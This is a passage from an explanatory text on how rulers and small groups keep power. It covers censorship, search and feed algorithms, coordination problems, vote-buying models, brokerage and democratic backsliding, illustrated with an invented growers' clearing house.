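In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) treat Fujimori's Peru as an early example of a type of regime that has since spread. Twentieth-century dictators mostly ruled by fear, and many publicised their brutality. Informational autocrats hold elections, allow some opposition and keep power mainly by persuading citizens that they are competent and public-spirited. Citizens can reason sensibly from what they see and still be wrong to believe this.

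The formal version, in Guriev and Treisman (2020), *A theory of informational autocracy*, resembles the growers' problem. Citizens cannot directly observe whether their leader is competent. They judge by their living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media, and they overthrow a leader they judge incompetent. The leader can spend money on propaganda, censoring the media, buying the elite's support or police to put down a revolt.

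Visible violence, such as shooting protesters, can undermine a government's effort to look competent. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, said he had explained this to China's premier after the Tiananmen Square massacre. When students had occupied schools in Singapore, he had cut off the water and electricity, told their parents that dysentery was about to spread, and waited.

To test whether such methods have replaced terror, Guriev and Treisman collected records on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Among those who started in the 1980s, 62 per cent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who started in the 2000s. This fall is steeper among leaders who faced no civil war or major insurgency. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent of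 those who started in the 1970s to 16 per cent of those who started in the 2000s. Human rights groups have become better at finding such cases, so the real declines may be larger.

Violence may have declined for reasons other than better-managed information. Guriev and Treisman themselves mention international pressure and the waning appeal of authoritarian ideologies after the Cold War. Opinion surveys more directly support their theory, which predicts a gap between an elite that can see the ruler's failings and a public that cannot. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, but in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical and are more aware of censorship.

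The data on killings end in 2015, so they cannot show whether the decline has lasted. Such regimes can return to open repression, as Turkey may have done after the 2016 coup attempt, when the authorities detained tens of thousands of people.

### Friction, flooding and the missing demand

A government can keep most people from seeing information without making it unobtainable. The political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguished three methods in her dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014), and expanded on them in a later book about China. As New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* defines them, fear means threatening people with punishment for spreading or seeking information, friction means making information take more time or money to get, and flooding means burying it under other material that distracts or confuses.

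The growers' five would use fear if they expelled anyone who telephoned a buyer to check a price. They would use friction if they kept the accounts in a back office open one morning a week, and flooding if they attached the accounts to a 90-page bulletin on pruning. Growers who learned of an expulsion would know that the five had something to hide, but those who never got round to visiting the back office might not suspect anything. In an interview for Farrell's *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts says that friction and flooding redirect internet users without making it obvious that censorship affects them.

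China's "Great Firewall", which blocks many foreign websites, works largely by making them inconvenient to reach. Anyone with a virtual private network, a tool that disguises where internet traffic is going, can get round it. Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes this friction as a tax on information. According to ChinaFile's *Censored*, Roberts finds that such controls can still be very effective, although many observers expected them to fail because they are so easy to evade. Like a default, friction has the most effect on people who care little about the matter. It can also fail abruptly. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many people got tools to reach it and then used them to visit other blocked sites for the first time.

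Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, measured the effect of removing the friction by giving university students in Beijing free tools to bypass the firewall for 18 months, while a control group stayed under ordinary censorship. The working paper reports 1,800 students, while Stanford SCCEI's summary of the version published in 2019, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports 1,400.

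Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also gave some students modest incentives to visit Western news outlets for four months. These students kept reading foreign news after the incentives stopped, spending on average 435 per cent more time on it. By the end, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying for uncensored access themselves.

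Chen and Yang conclude from this pattern that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news, much as many Google users had underestimated Bing before they tried it. The pattern counts against fear as the reason the students had stayed away, because four months of small rewards would not have made foreign news any safer to read.

The reading also made the students more knowledgeable about censored events, less trusting of the government and more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. On a combined ranking of knowledge, attitudes and intentions, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Some of these outcomes are stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than actions.

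Knowledge spread slowly between students. If a student regularly read foreign news and learned about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simple model of the student population that Chen and Yang based on these results, the firewall remains effective even if many more students get free access, but if all of them also receive the encouragement, enough start reading for the whole population to become informed. The data cover only students at Beijing universities, and roommates rather than wider circles of friends, so the prediction may not hold for the whole country.

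Yang told the American Economic Association that researchers had long treated censorship as "just a story about the supply of information". The experiment suggests that much of censorship's effect can come from weak demand for the censored information, at least until something gives people a reason to look for it.

### Search rankings and social media feeds

Private companies also influence what people see without blocking anything, because a search engine or social media feed has to put some items first. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on how much the order of search results could affect an election. Undecided voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine to read about the candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others first saw pages favouring the opponent. The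 biased rankings increased the number of participants who supported the favoured candidate by 20 per cent or more, where a rise from 50 to 60 in every hundred would count as 20 per cent. Many participants did not notice the bias.

Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, replied that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate users, but the experiments were about what a search engine could do, not what Google had done. A more serious objection is that the setting was artificial. In the early experiments, Americans read about an Australian election, on which few had any opinion, in a single sitting with no other source. The Indian participants were real voters during the 2014 general election, which partly answers the objection, but the researchers still measured their preferences straight after the search and did not observe their votes.

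Evidence from ordinary use is less alarming, but it mostly concerns "filter bubbles", in which people see ever more of what they already believe. Studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube have found little sign of them, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. A search engine that showed everyone the same slanted list could still influence an election without creating any bubbles.

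Larger experiments have tested the effects of social media feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. This may mean that feed algorithms do not affect political opinions, or that they had already done so and the effect persisted after the algorithm was removed.

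Gauthier and colleagues designed an experiment that could test both directions. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users, 76 per cent of whom had the algorithmic feed, the default. They paid each participant to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

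Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues than those who did not switch. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party did not change.

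People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and people who were new to it began following conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was off, so the activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

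The result on X shows that finding no effect from switching an algorithm off is weak evidence that the algorithm never had one, though it does not prove that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's opinions before 2020. The comparison on X is also limited because the researchers did not assign people's starting feeds. People who had opted out of the default may have been easier to influence, or may have differed in other ways. There were also fewer of them, about 1,200, so the estimates for them are less precise.

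The experiment also does not show whether anyone at X intended the shift. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. An algorithm that selects posts for the attention they attract could produce a political slant that nobody planned, much like the drift in the growers' sales towards the varieties in the market reports.

### Why the effects differ

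Participants in a laboratory experiment see whatever information the researcher gives them, but outside the laboratory people have to want the information, or at least not avoid it. The Beijing experiment included both situations. Students given only access were in roughly the same position as people outside a laboratory, and access had almost no effect on them. Students who also received incentives were more like laboratory participants, and their views changed substantially. An experiment in which everyone reads the material can therefore give a fair estimate of its effect on readers but greatly overstate its effect on a population.

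People outside the laboratory also have firmer opinions and other sources of information. In the growers' test, a member who initially gives a project a chance of 0.3 moves to 0.5 when the project passes and votes yes, but one who starts at 0.1 moves only to about 0.2 and still votes no. Participants choosing between unfamiliar foreign politicians resemble the first member, while many voters in a national election are more like the second. Even so, a small effect on a few undecided voters can decide a close election.

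The short length of the X experiment further complicates the comparison. Philine Widmer, one of its researchers, told PsyPost that effects of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may change quickly, whereas party identity may take much longer to change than an experiment lasts. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the effect would keep growing at the same rate over a decade. Most of the change might come early, when people choose which accounts to follow, and then level off.

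Long exposure also makes it harder to measure a source's effect by removing it. Growers who have read the five's market reports for ten seasons will keep their beliefs about the market when the reports stop. They may also keep buying from the suppliers and consulting the advisers that the reports recommended. If a researcher stopped the reports for one season and found no change in opinion, she could not tell whether the reports had never mattered or had already shaped the growers' opinions. To find out, she would need to study growers who had not yet read them.

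## Control of coordination

Suppose the growers no longer rely on reports from the five, and all ninety-five know about the quality-fund clause and object to it. They may still keep signing, because a grower who is the only one to strike it out can lose much more than the $100 a season the clause costs her.

### Waiting for the others

If the five expel a grower for striking out the clause, that grower loses $2,000 in sales. But they cannot expel many growers, because the house needs fruit to sell. If twenty or more strike out the clause, the five will have to keep them as members and exempt them from the charge.

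A grower who signs loses $100 for certain. If she strikes out the clause, she loses nothing when at least nineteen others do the same, and $2,000 otherwise. A 5 per cent chance of losing $2,000 is as bad on average as losing $100, so striking out the clause is the better choice only if she is more than 95 per cent sure that at least nineteen others will do so too. Growers with the same wishes can therefore reach either of two outcomes, depending on what they expect of one another. If they all expect the others to strike out the clause, they all do so and lose nothing. If they all expect the others to sign, signing is the best choice for each of them, and they all sign.

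In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Chwe (2001) calls this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part in a joint action only if others do. He distinguishes it from a free-rider problem, in which each person would rather leave the work to others, whatever the others do. The growers would also face some free riding if twenty protesters could get the clause abolished for everyone. Penalties can deter free riders, but Chwe points out that people usually join in punishing someone only if others do too, so a group has to coordinate before it can penalise anyone.

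People usually solve coordination problems by communicating, but how they communicate matters. If an accountant writes privately to each of the ninety-five growers, urging them to strike out the clause, every grower has the message but none knows whether anyone else has it. If he adds a list of recipients, each grower knows that the others have been told, but may wonder whether they noticed the list and are counting on her. If he reads the letter aloud at a meeting, everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it. The message is then common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe compares this to the difference between copying people openly into an email and blind-copying them.

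Without common knowledge, people can badly misjudge one another's views. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area favoured it. He also suggests that common knowledge may not require people to think through endless layers of "she knows that I know", since two people who make eye contact when something happens grasp the situation at once. Experiments reported in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* support him. Participants could work alone for a sure payment or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when the terms were common knowledge than when both partners merely knew them.

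The five convene the meetings and keep the membership list, so they control much of the growers' coordination infrastructure, meaning the channels, meetings, platforms and shared standards through which people find one another and act together. They can prevent a boycott by replacing the annual meeting with individual appointments, without threatening anyone. Each grower can complain at her appointment and still not learn how many others have complained.

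A government can also avoid giving people an event to react to together. Chwe describes how Egypt kept the price of a loaf of bread constant for decades, apart from an attempt to raise it in 1977 that led to major riots. Afterwards the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Everyone learns of a price rise on the same day, but with these changes Egyptians could notice that their own bread was different without being able to tell how many others had noticed.

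### Wronging one group at a time

A ruler can make coordination harder by treating people differently, so that they don't all have the same complaint. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. The ruler can violate the rights of either group, and the groups then decide separately whether to resist. A group that resists suffers some loss, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

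The figures in this clearing house example are invented. The clearing house can survive a boycott by either the apple growers or the pear growers, but not by both. The five impose a special charge of $30,000 a season on the pear growers. A boycott costs each bloc that joins it $10,000. If the pear growers boycott alone, they lose $40,000 instead of $30,000, so they will not do so. If the apple growers join them, the five have to withdraw the charge, and each bloc loses only $10,000. But the apple growers were not paying the charge, so this season they would lose $10,000 and gain nothing.

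The apple growers have a reason to help the pear growers if they think about later seasons. If they don't help now, the five may charge them $30,000 next year, and the pear growers are unlikely to help them then. Losing $10,000 once is better than risking that. The five can change this by giving the apple growers $10,000 a season out of the pear growers' money. The five still keep $20,000, and the apple growers now profit from the charge for as long as they trust the five not to charge them too.

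Both outcomes can last indefinitely, whether the blocs defend each other and the five leave both alone, or the five exploit one bloc with the other's support. Weingast concludes that limits on a government hold only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them, and that citizens in different situations will struggle to agree by themselves on which limits to defend. A constitution can help by stating in advance which acts everyone should resist. For the growers, a rule against imposing a special charge on any bloc would do this, provided that the apple growers resisted a breach even when they profited from it.

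Weingast applies the model to England in the 1680s. The crown first moved against the Whigs, one of the two main parties, while the Tories acquiesced. When James II then threatened the Tories too, the two parties joined to remove him, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed royal acts that both considered illegitimate. The sequence fits the model well, but religion and a Dutch army also played a large part in James's fall.

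Rulers also depend on the officials who carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that human rights laws can restrain a government by changing how administrators expect one another to act. An official who alone refuses an unlawful order is easy to replace, but if the law is common knowledge, she has more reason to expect her colleagues to refuse too. On this argument, publicising a law can make a government more likely to obey it. Expectations can also sustain obedience, and coup plotters have to overcome them when they recruit officers. Chwe quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people will all obey someone claiming to be their superior if each believes that the others will.

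### Nine delegates and a promise

People in these examples can often do better by talking to one another, but *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes an offer against which talking does not help.

Suppose the growers elect nine delegates, who decide by open majority vote whether to sell the warehouse cheaply to a company the five own. Each delegate loses 100 if the sale goes through, so without interference all nine would vote no. The five promise each delegate 1 for a yes vote, or 101 if that vote is decisive, meaning the sale would have failed without it. Each delegate's result depends on how many of the other eight vote yes.

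| Yes votes among the other eight | If the delegate votes no | If the delegate votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 (sale fails either way) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (delegate decides) | 0 | −100 + 101 = 1 |
| 5 to 8 (sale passes either way) | −100 | −100 + 1 = −99 |

Voting yes leaves a delegate better off by 1 in every row, so all nine vote yes. The sale would have passed with eight votes, so no single vote is decisive and nobody collects 101. The five pay 9 in total and impose losses of 900. To buy the warehouse from a sole owner who stood to lose 100 by selling, they would have had to pay at least 100. The committee of nine is cheaper to buy because no single delegate controls the outcome.

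The larger promise is the main reason the delegates vote yes, yet it leaves no payment for an auditor to find, because it ensures that the vote is never close enough for the payment to come due. The five still need enough money to make the promise credible, since a vote of five to four would oblige them to pay 101 to each of the five delegates who voted yes. The smaller payments can be worth no more than a lunch. The five can also avoid a suspicious unanimous vote by making the offer to only six delegates. The sale then passes by six to three, still with no decisive vote, and the record looks like ordinary disagreement.

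Even if the delegates meet the night before and all swear to vote no, each still does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. Common knowledge helps people who want to act if others act, but these delegates want to vote yes regardless. The offer has put them in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result they all dislike.

A secret ballot defeats this scheme because the five can no longer see who voted yes. If they can reward only the outcome, they have to make five of the nine delegates want the sale, which costs slightly more than 100 each, or about 500 in total. That is more than fifty times the original price, but still less than the 900 that the delegates lose. If the sale were worth 600 to the five, they would still pay for it. The secret ballot also protects the delegates only if they believe it is secret. Ascencio and Chang argue that an offer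 to buy a vote can itself weaken this belief, since a voter may wonder why anyone would pay for a vote they could not check.

Delegates can also protect themselves with a binding agreement. If each delegate deposits 200 and forfeits it to the others by voting yes, the promised payment of 1 is no longer tempting. Dal Bó suggests that legislators may find disciplined political parties useful for this reason. But the agreement requires visible votes, so it is hard to combine with a secret ballot. Requiring unanimity also helps, because it makes every yes vote decisive and raises the price to 900, but it lets any one delegate block a good proposal.

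Open votes have another advantage if the growers are watching and will dismiss any delegate who votes for the sale. The delegate would then be dismissed whether or not the vote was decisive, and the five have to compensate for that too. Dal Bó therefore favours secrecy in general elections, where voters answer only to themselves, and open voting in legislatures whose constituents are well informed and hold their representatives to account. If constituents misunderstand the issue, open voting can make matters worse.

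Even an unenforceable promise may help if people dislike breaking it. In a field experiment in the Philippines, Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2014) invited voters to promise not to take money for their votes. Most agreed, and the invitation reduced vote-selling by 10.9 percentage points in the election with the smallest stakes, but had less effect in races with larger payments. A delegate who would feel slightly ashamed of voting yes could turn down the five's offer of 1, though perhaps not their offer of 10.

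Dal Bó's result is a theorem about what a well-placed buyer could do. He offers it as one explanation for why some interest groups receive benefits worth thousands of times what they spend on politics, but other explanations are possible, including that the recorded spending did not buy the benefits. The scheme is also less likely to work if a rival bids for the same votes, though even a small cost of entry may keep rivals out.

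### What Chinese censors deleted

A government can also remove the messages that would let people act together. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) examined whether China's censors mainly wanted to prevent collective action or to suppress criticism. They studied the deletion of individual posts, a more direct method than the friction and flooding that Roberts described elsewhere.

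In the first half of 2011, researchers downloaded social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, and later checked which had been deleted. The sample contained 3,674,698 posts in 85 topic areas, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, of which the researchers randomly selected 127,283 for further analysis. Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall, usually within 24 hours. A topic's political sensitivity was a poor predictor of deletion. Censors removed 24 per cent of posts in the areas the researchers had expected to be most sensitive, compared with 16 per cent in the least sensitive.

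The timing of deletions was a better guide. The researchers found 87 bursts, short periods when the number of posts on a topic rose sharply, and identified the event behind each one. They classed an event as having potential for collective action if it involved a protest or a crowd, people who had organised crowds before, or the kind of nationalism that had led to protests. For each burst, they calculated the share of posts deleted during the burst minus the share deleted at other times.

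| Event behind the burst | Average change in the share deleted |
|---|---|
| Potential for collective action | up 27 percentage points |
| Government policy | down 1 point |
| Other news | down 4 points |

Censors deleted posts that praised the government at about the same rate as posts that attacked it. In three cases with potential for collective action, they deleted about 80 per cent of each. For three sensitive policy topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10 per cent of each. One post that survived accused the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, of shameless greed and said that its officials all had mistresses. Censors soon deleted another post that praised official housing policy and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou.

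Some of the deleted posts had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy it in Zhejiang province, and censors removed much of the discussion. They also deleted posts on a local website supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government also supported. King and his colleagues think this was probably because he had a record of organising people. The two exceptions to the general pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which censors removed at a high rate all the time.

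These findings suggest that common knowledge of a grievance did not worry the censors much by itself. During the burst of posts about rising food prices, people could see that many others were complaining, yet most of the posts stayed up. A protest or a known organiser also gives people something definite to join. The growers' five might tolerate angry letters about the quality fund on the noticeboard but take down a note that read "Barn, Tuesday, seven o'clock".

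King and colleagues could not observe self-censorship, automatic blocking of banned words or the effect of arrests, and they acknowledge that they may have missed the discussions that mattered most to the government. People who feared arrest may never have written the most threatening criticism. The researchers also inferred the government's aims from what it deleted. Their data cover a few months in 2011, so the findings do not establish how much criticism China's censors have tolerated since.

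### The Medici as brokers

The growers may depend on the five for introductions as well as for a meeting place. If the apple growers and the pear growers know each other only through the five, the five are brokers, people who connect others who have no direct connection. A broker can pass on, delay or withhold messages, and can give each side a different impression of what the other wants.

The best-known study of political brokerage is about Florence in the early fifteenth century, when a few dozen leading families competed to control an elected government. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, reconstructed the marriages, business partnerships and other ties among these families to explain how the Medici, a banking family, came to dominate the city. The Medici married mostly into established families from other neighbourhoods, and did business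 with newly risen families in their own. These two groups had few ties to each other, and the established families looked down on the newcomers. Only the Medici were connected to both, so their supporters had to go through them to act together.

Network researchers often use the Florentine marriages to show how to measure such a position. They find the shortest chain of marriages connecting each pair of families, and count how often a given family lies on the chains between others. The economist Matthew Jackson calculates in *Social and Economic Networks* (2008) that the Medici lay on just over half of these chains, about twice the share of the next family. The Strozzi, who were richer than the Medici, lay on about a tenth.

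The Medici's opponents had many more ties among themselves, but they also had several leaders of similar rank, and their ties pulled them in different directions. Chwe argues that people whose friends also know one another are better at creating common knowledge, which should have helped the opponents, but dense ties don't necessarily settle who should give the orders. The opposing families managed to exile Cosimo, the head of the Medici family, in 1433. When a new government was about to recall him a year later, Rinaldo degli Albizzi called out armed supporters to prevent it, but important allies hesitated or stayed away and the attempt collapsed.

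Padgett and Ansell think this network grew out of earlier class conflict, a fiscal crisis and many separate decisions about marriage and trade, and that Cosimo learned to use it rather than designing it. He rarely committed himself in public, which let different supporters each believe that he was on their side. Brokerage only partly explains his success, because the Medici also had a very profitable bank and their opponents had led Florence through an expensive and unsuccessful war. The network best explains why Medici supporters turned up when their leader called and their opponents' supporters did not.

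### Hubs in the financial system

Brokers can also be organisations that move messages or money for a whole industry. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because new users prefer to join where most others already are. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information from the traffic, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which it calls the chokepoint effect.

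Their main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries the messages banks send one another about payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to demand SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. The public learned of this only when newspapers reported it in 2006. In the meantime, banks had gone on using SWIFT as before, and their messages had let American officials see payments between other countries.

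In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions, after heavy pressure from the United States. The banks regained access in 2016 after an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. When the United States abandoned the agreement and reimposed sanctions in 2018, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, even though the European Union opposed the American decision. Iran's oil exports fell steeply in 2012, but the European Union also banned imports of Iranian oil that year, so the fall cannot be attributed to the loss of SWIFT access alone.

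Reading the messages fits the definition of structural control, because the banks received no order or threat. Disconnecting a country is open coercion, and it shows every other user of the hub what might happen to it. Russia began to build its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians discussed removing the country from SWIFT. In the growers' case, the five could study everyone's sales records for years without causing alarm, but if they refused even once to pass on a grower's payments, the others might start looking for another bank.

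### Other ways to reach one another

Building another channel does not help much if the people one needs to reach will not use it. In 2019, Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company meant to let European businesses trade with Iran without sending payments through channels exposed to American sanctions. It completed a single transaction, an export of medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. Iran was partly to blame for the lack of business, but many European companies were also unwilling to risk their access to the American market for a small amount of trade. Leaving a hub is a coordination problem, since each user wants to leave only if enough others do.

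Portability, the ability to take one's records or identity to another provider, makes it easier for one person to leave, and there is good evidence that it can reduce a provider's power over prices. In 1993 the United States let businesses keep their toll-free telephone numbers when they changed carrier. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, V. Brian Viard (2007) found that AT&T reduced its margins on contracts with toll-free service relative to those without it. But a grower who takes her sales records to a new clearing house loses touch with the buyers and growers who stay behind, whereas a telephone customer who changes carrier can still call everyone else.

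Interoperability removes that loss by letting users of different services deal with one another. If the old house had to pass on orders and messages to members of the new one, a single grower could move without waiting for nineteen others. Email already works this way across providers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones on request. In November 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with users of two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. The feature is off by default and WhatsApp users have to turn it on, so a newcomer to BirdyChat still cannot reach most of them. The connection may therefore make little difference until people have a reason to use it.

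Independent associations can give people a meeting place that the dominant group does not control. In East Germany, the Protestant churches were among the few organisations outside the ruling party's command, and St Nicholas Church in Leipzig held prayers for peace every Monday evening. In the autumn of 1989, people who wanted to protest therefore knew when and where others would gather, even without an announcement. Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) traces how East Germans learned from the size of each Monday's demonstration how widespread discontent was. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, the police did not stop them, and the crowds grew in the following weeks. The weekly prayers made it much easier for protesters to find one another, though the church did not cause the discontent and Soviet restraint also mattered a great deal.

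Associations are also useful to people who want to take power. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that Nazi Party membership grew faster in German towns with more clubs and associations per head, including choirs and animal breeders' societies. The connection was weaker in Prussia, where the state government was more stable than elsewhere in Germany.

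## How small advantages become lasting

The clause in the contract form brings the five growers $9,500 a season. The others could undo this at one well-attended meeting, so the five have a reason to spend some of the money on keeping the clause. Suppose in the first season they pay for a longer market report, which more growers read. In the second they pay the joining fees of ten new members, who rent land from them and vote as they ask. In the third they raise the levy on the form from 1 to 2 per cent, then use the ten votes to help pass a rule requiring a two-thirds majority to change the form. The fund now brings in about twice as much, which the five can spend on the next change.

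Entrenchment means using power now to make that power harder to remove later. It can turn a small advantage into a lasting one, but only if the advantage grows faster than other people undo it.

### Growth and correction

Suppose a governing party has an advantage of A percentage points at elections, beyond what its popularity would earn. In each cycle the party uses its office to enlarge the advantage by a share r. Opponents, courts and journalists then remove a share c of the result, which leaves

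A × (1 + r) × (1 − c).

Suppose an advantage grows by a fraction r each cycle and opponents then remove a fraction c of it. The advantage lasts only if (1 + r)(1 − c) is at least 1. If r = 0.2 and opponents remove nothing, an advantage of 2 points passes 10 after nine cycles. If they remove a fifth each cycle, the factor is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and about 1.4 points are left after nine cycles. Removing a sixth each cycle would hold the advantage at 2 points.

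Correction takes much longer if it starts late. If opponents do nothing for nine cycles and then begin to remove a fifth of the advantage each cycle, they need 41 more cycles to bring it below 2 points. They may also become weaker as the party becomes stronger. If the party's hold on the media reduces c from 0.2 to 0.15, the factor rises to 1.02, and an advantage that was shrinking starts to grow.

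These figures are invented, and r and c would be very hard to measure in a real country. The model also leaves out some limits on growth, such as the cost of paying supporters every year. Its most serious problem is that opponents can only reduce the advantage gradually, whereas an election can transfer a great deal of power at once.

### One lawful step after another

Elected leaders can go through many such cycles without openly breaking a rule. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls this executive aggrandizement. The leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one, through votes or legal decrees, and so can present each change as the will of the people.

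Ecuador shows how one step towards concentrated power can make the next easier. Rafael Correa, who first won the presidency in 2006, asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 per cent did. The assembly sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. In 2013 his party won 73 per cent of the seats, while its strongest competitor won less than 9 per cent. That was more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Poverty and inequality had also fallen sharply under Correa, so his party would probably have done well under the old rules too.

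In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government focused on the courts and the press. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges of the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law increased the justice minister's control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months the authorities had removed more than 3,000 judges. Many media companies belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, and they fired more than eighty journalists during the 2013 Gezi Park protests.

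Bermeo argues that resistance to such changes tends to be weak because few people will march over district boundaries or the membership of an electoral commission, and a government can dismiss the judges and journalists who do object as special interests. She adds that aggrandizement happens where a leader already has majority support and the opposition is divided. In the model's terms, c is likely to be low where r is high.

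The legal scholar Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) describes leaders who use legal mechanisms that also exist in respected democracies to keep other parties from winning office. They sue a newspaper for libel where earlier rulers would have closed it, or prosecute an opponent for tax evasion. When critics object to Russia's criminal defamation law, Russian officials can point out that Canada, Italy and the United States have such laws too.

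A law's effect abroad is weak evidence of its effect at home, because the effect depends on who enforces the law and what other laws surround it. Varol therefore asks whether a practice makes incumbents harder to unseat. This is hard to judge from results alone, since, as he notes, satisfied voters may also keep a party in power for decades. In *Autocratic Legalism*, Kim Lane Scheppele is more hopeful about recognising the pattern early, because leaders who consolidate power through law often borrow tactics from one another.

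### What voters will overlook

Voters are the most obvious check, since they can remove a leader who goes too far. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how many Americans would do so. In 2018 they showed each of 1,691 people 16 pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature and asked them to choose one from each pair. The candidates' age, profession, party, policies and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as wanting the governor to ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

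When respondents chose between pairs of candidates, an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. In pairs that resembled real elections, where party and policies usually go together, the loss was only 3.5 per cent. In contests between the parties, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when both candidates were democratic. This fell to 54.8 per cent when their party's candidate took an undemocratic position, a loss of about 13 in every 100 of the party's supporters. Ignorance does not explain why most supporters stayed, because in an earlier survey the great majority of the same people had correctly identified such practices as undemocratic.

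Graham and Svolik explain the result with a model in which voters dislike undemocratic conduct but also care about policy. Let d be the weight a voter gives to democracy, a the weight given to policy, and D the distance between the two candidates' platforms. The voters who will always choose the more democratic candidate are those whose ideal policy lies within a band in the middle, of width

d / (a × D).

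If the platforms move twice as far apart, the band becomes half as wide. A voter outside it would have to accept a much worse policy to punish the candidate, and prefers not to.

A loss of 3.5 per cent can still decide a close race. But if a new electoral law gains five points for the party that passes it, the party comes out ahead even after voters punish it. This comparison is rough, since respondents chose between invented candidates and saw one violation at a time, with no campaign or earlier violations to consider.

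Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Congress in Montana, assaulted a reporter on the eve of a special election, after many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared those votes with the ones cast the next day and found that voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. He won by six points. A crime by one man is an imperfect stand-in for a change in the rules, but if anything it is easier to condemn.

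*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) compares sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States. It stresses three causes of backsliding: polarisation, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the gradual pace of the abuses, which divides and disorients the opposition. Hungary under Viktor Orbán had all three.

### Hungary from 2010

Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010. They received 68 per cent of the seats because the electoral law, which Fidesz had not written, favoured large parties. Fidesz therefore started with a large advantage, since two-thirds of parliament could amend the constitution.

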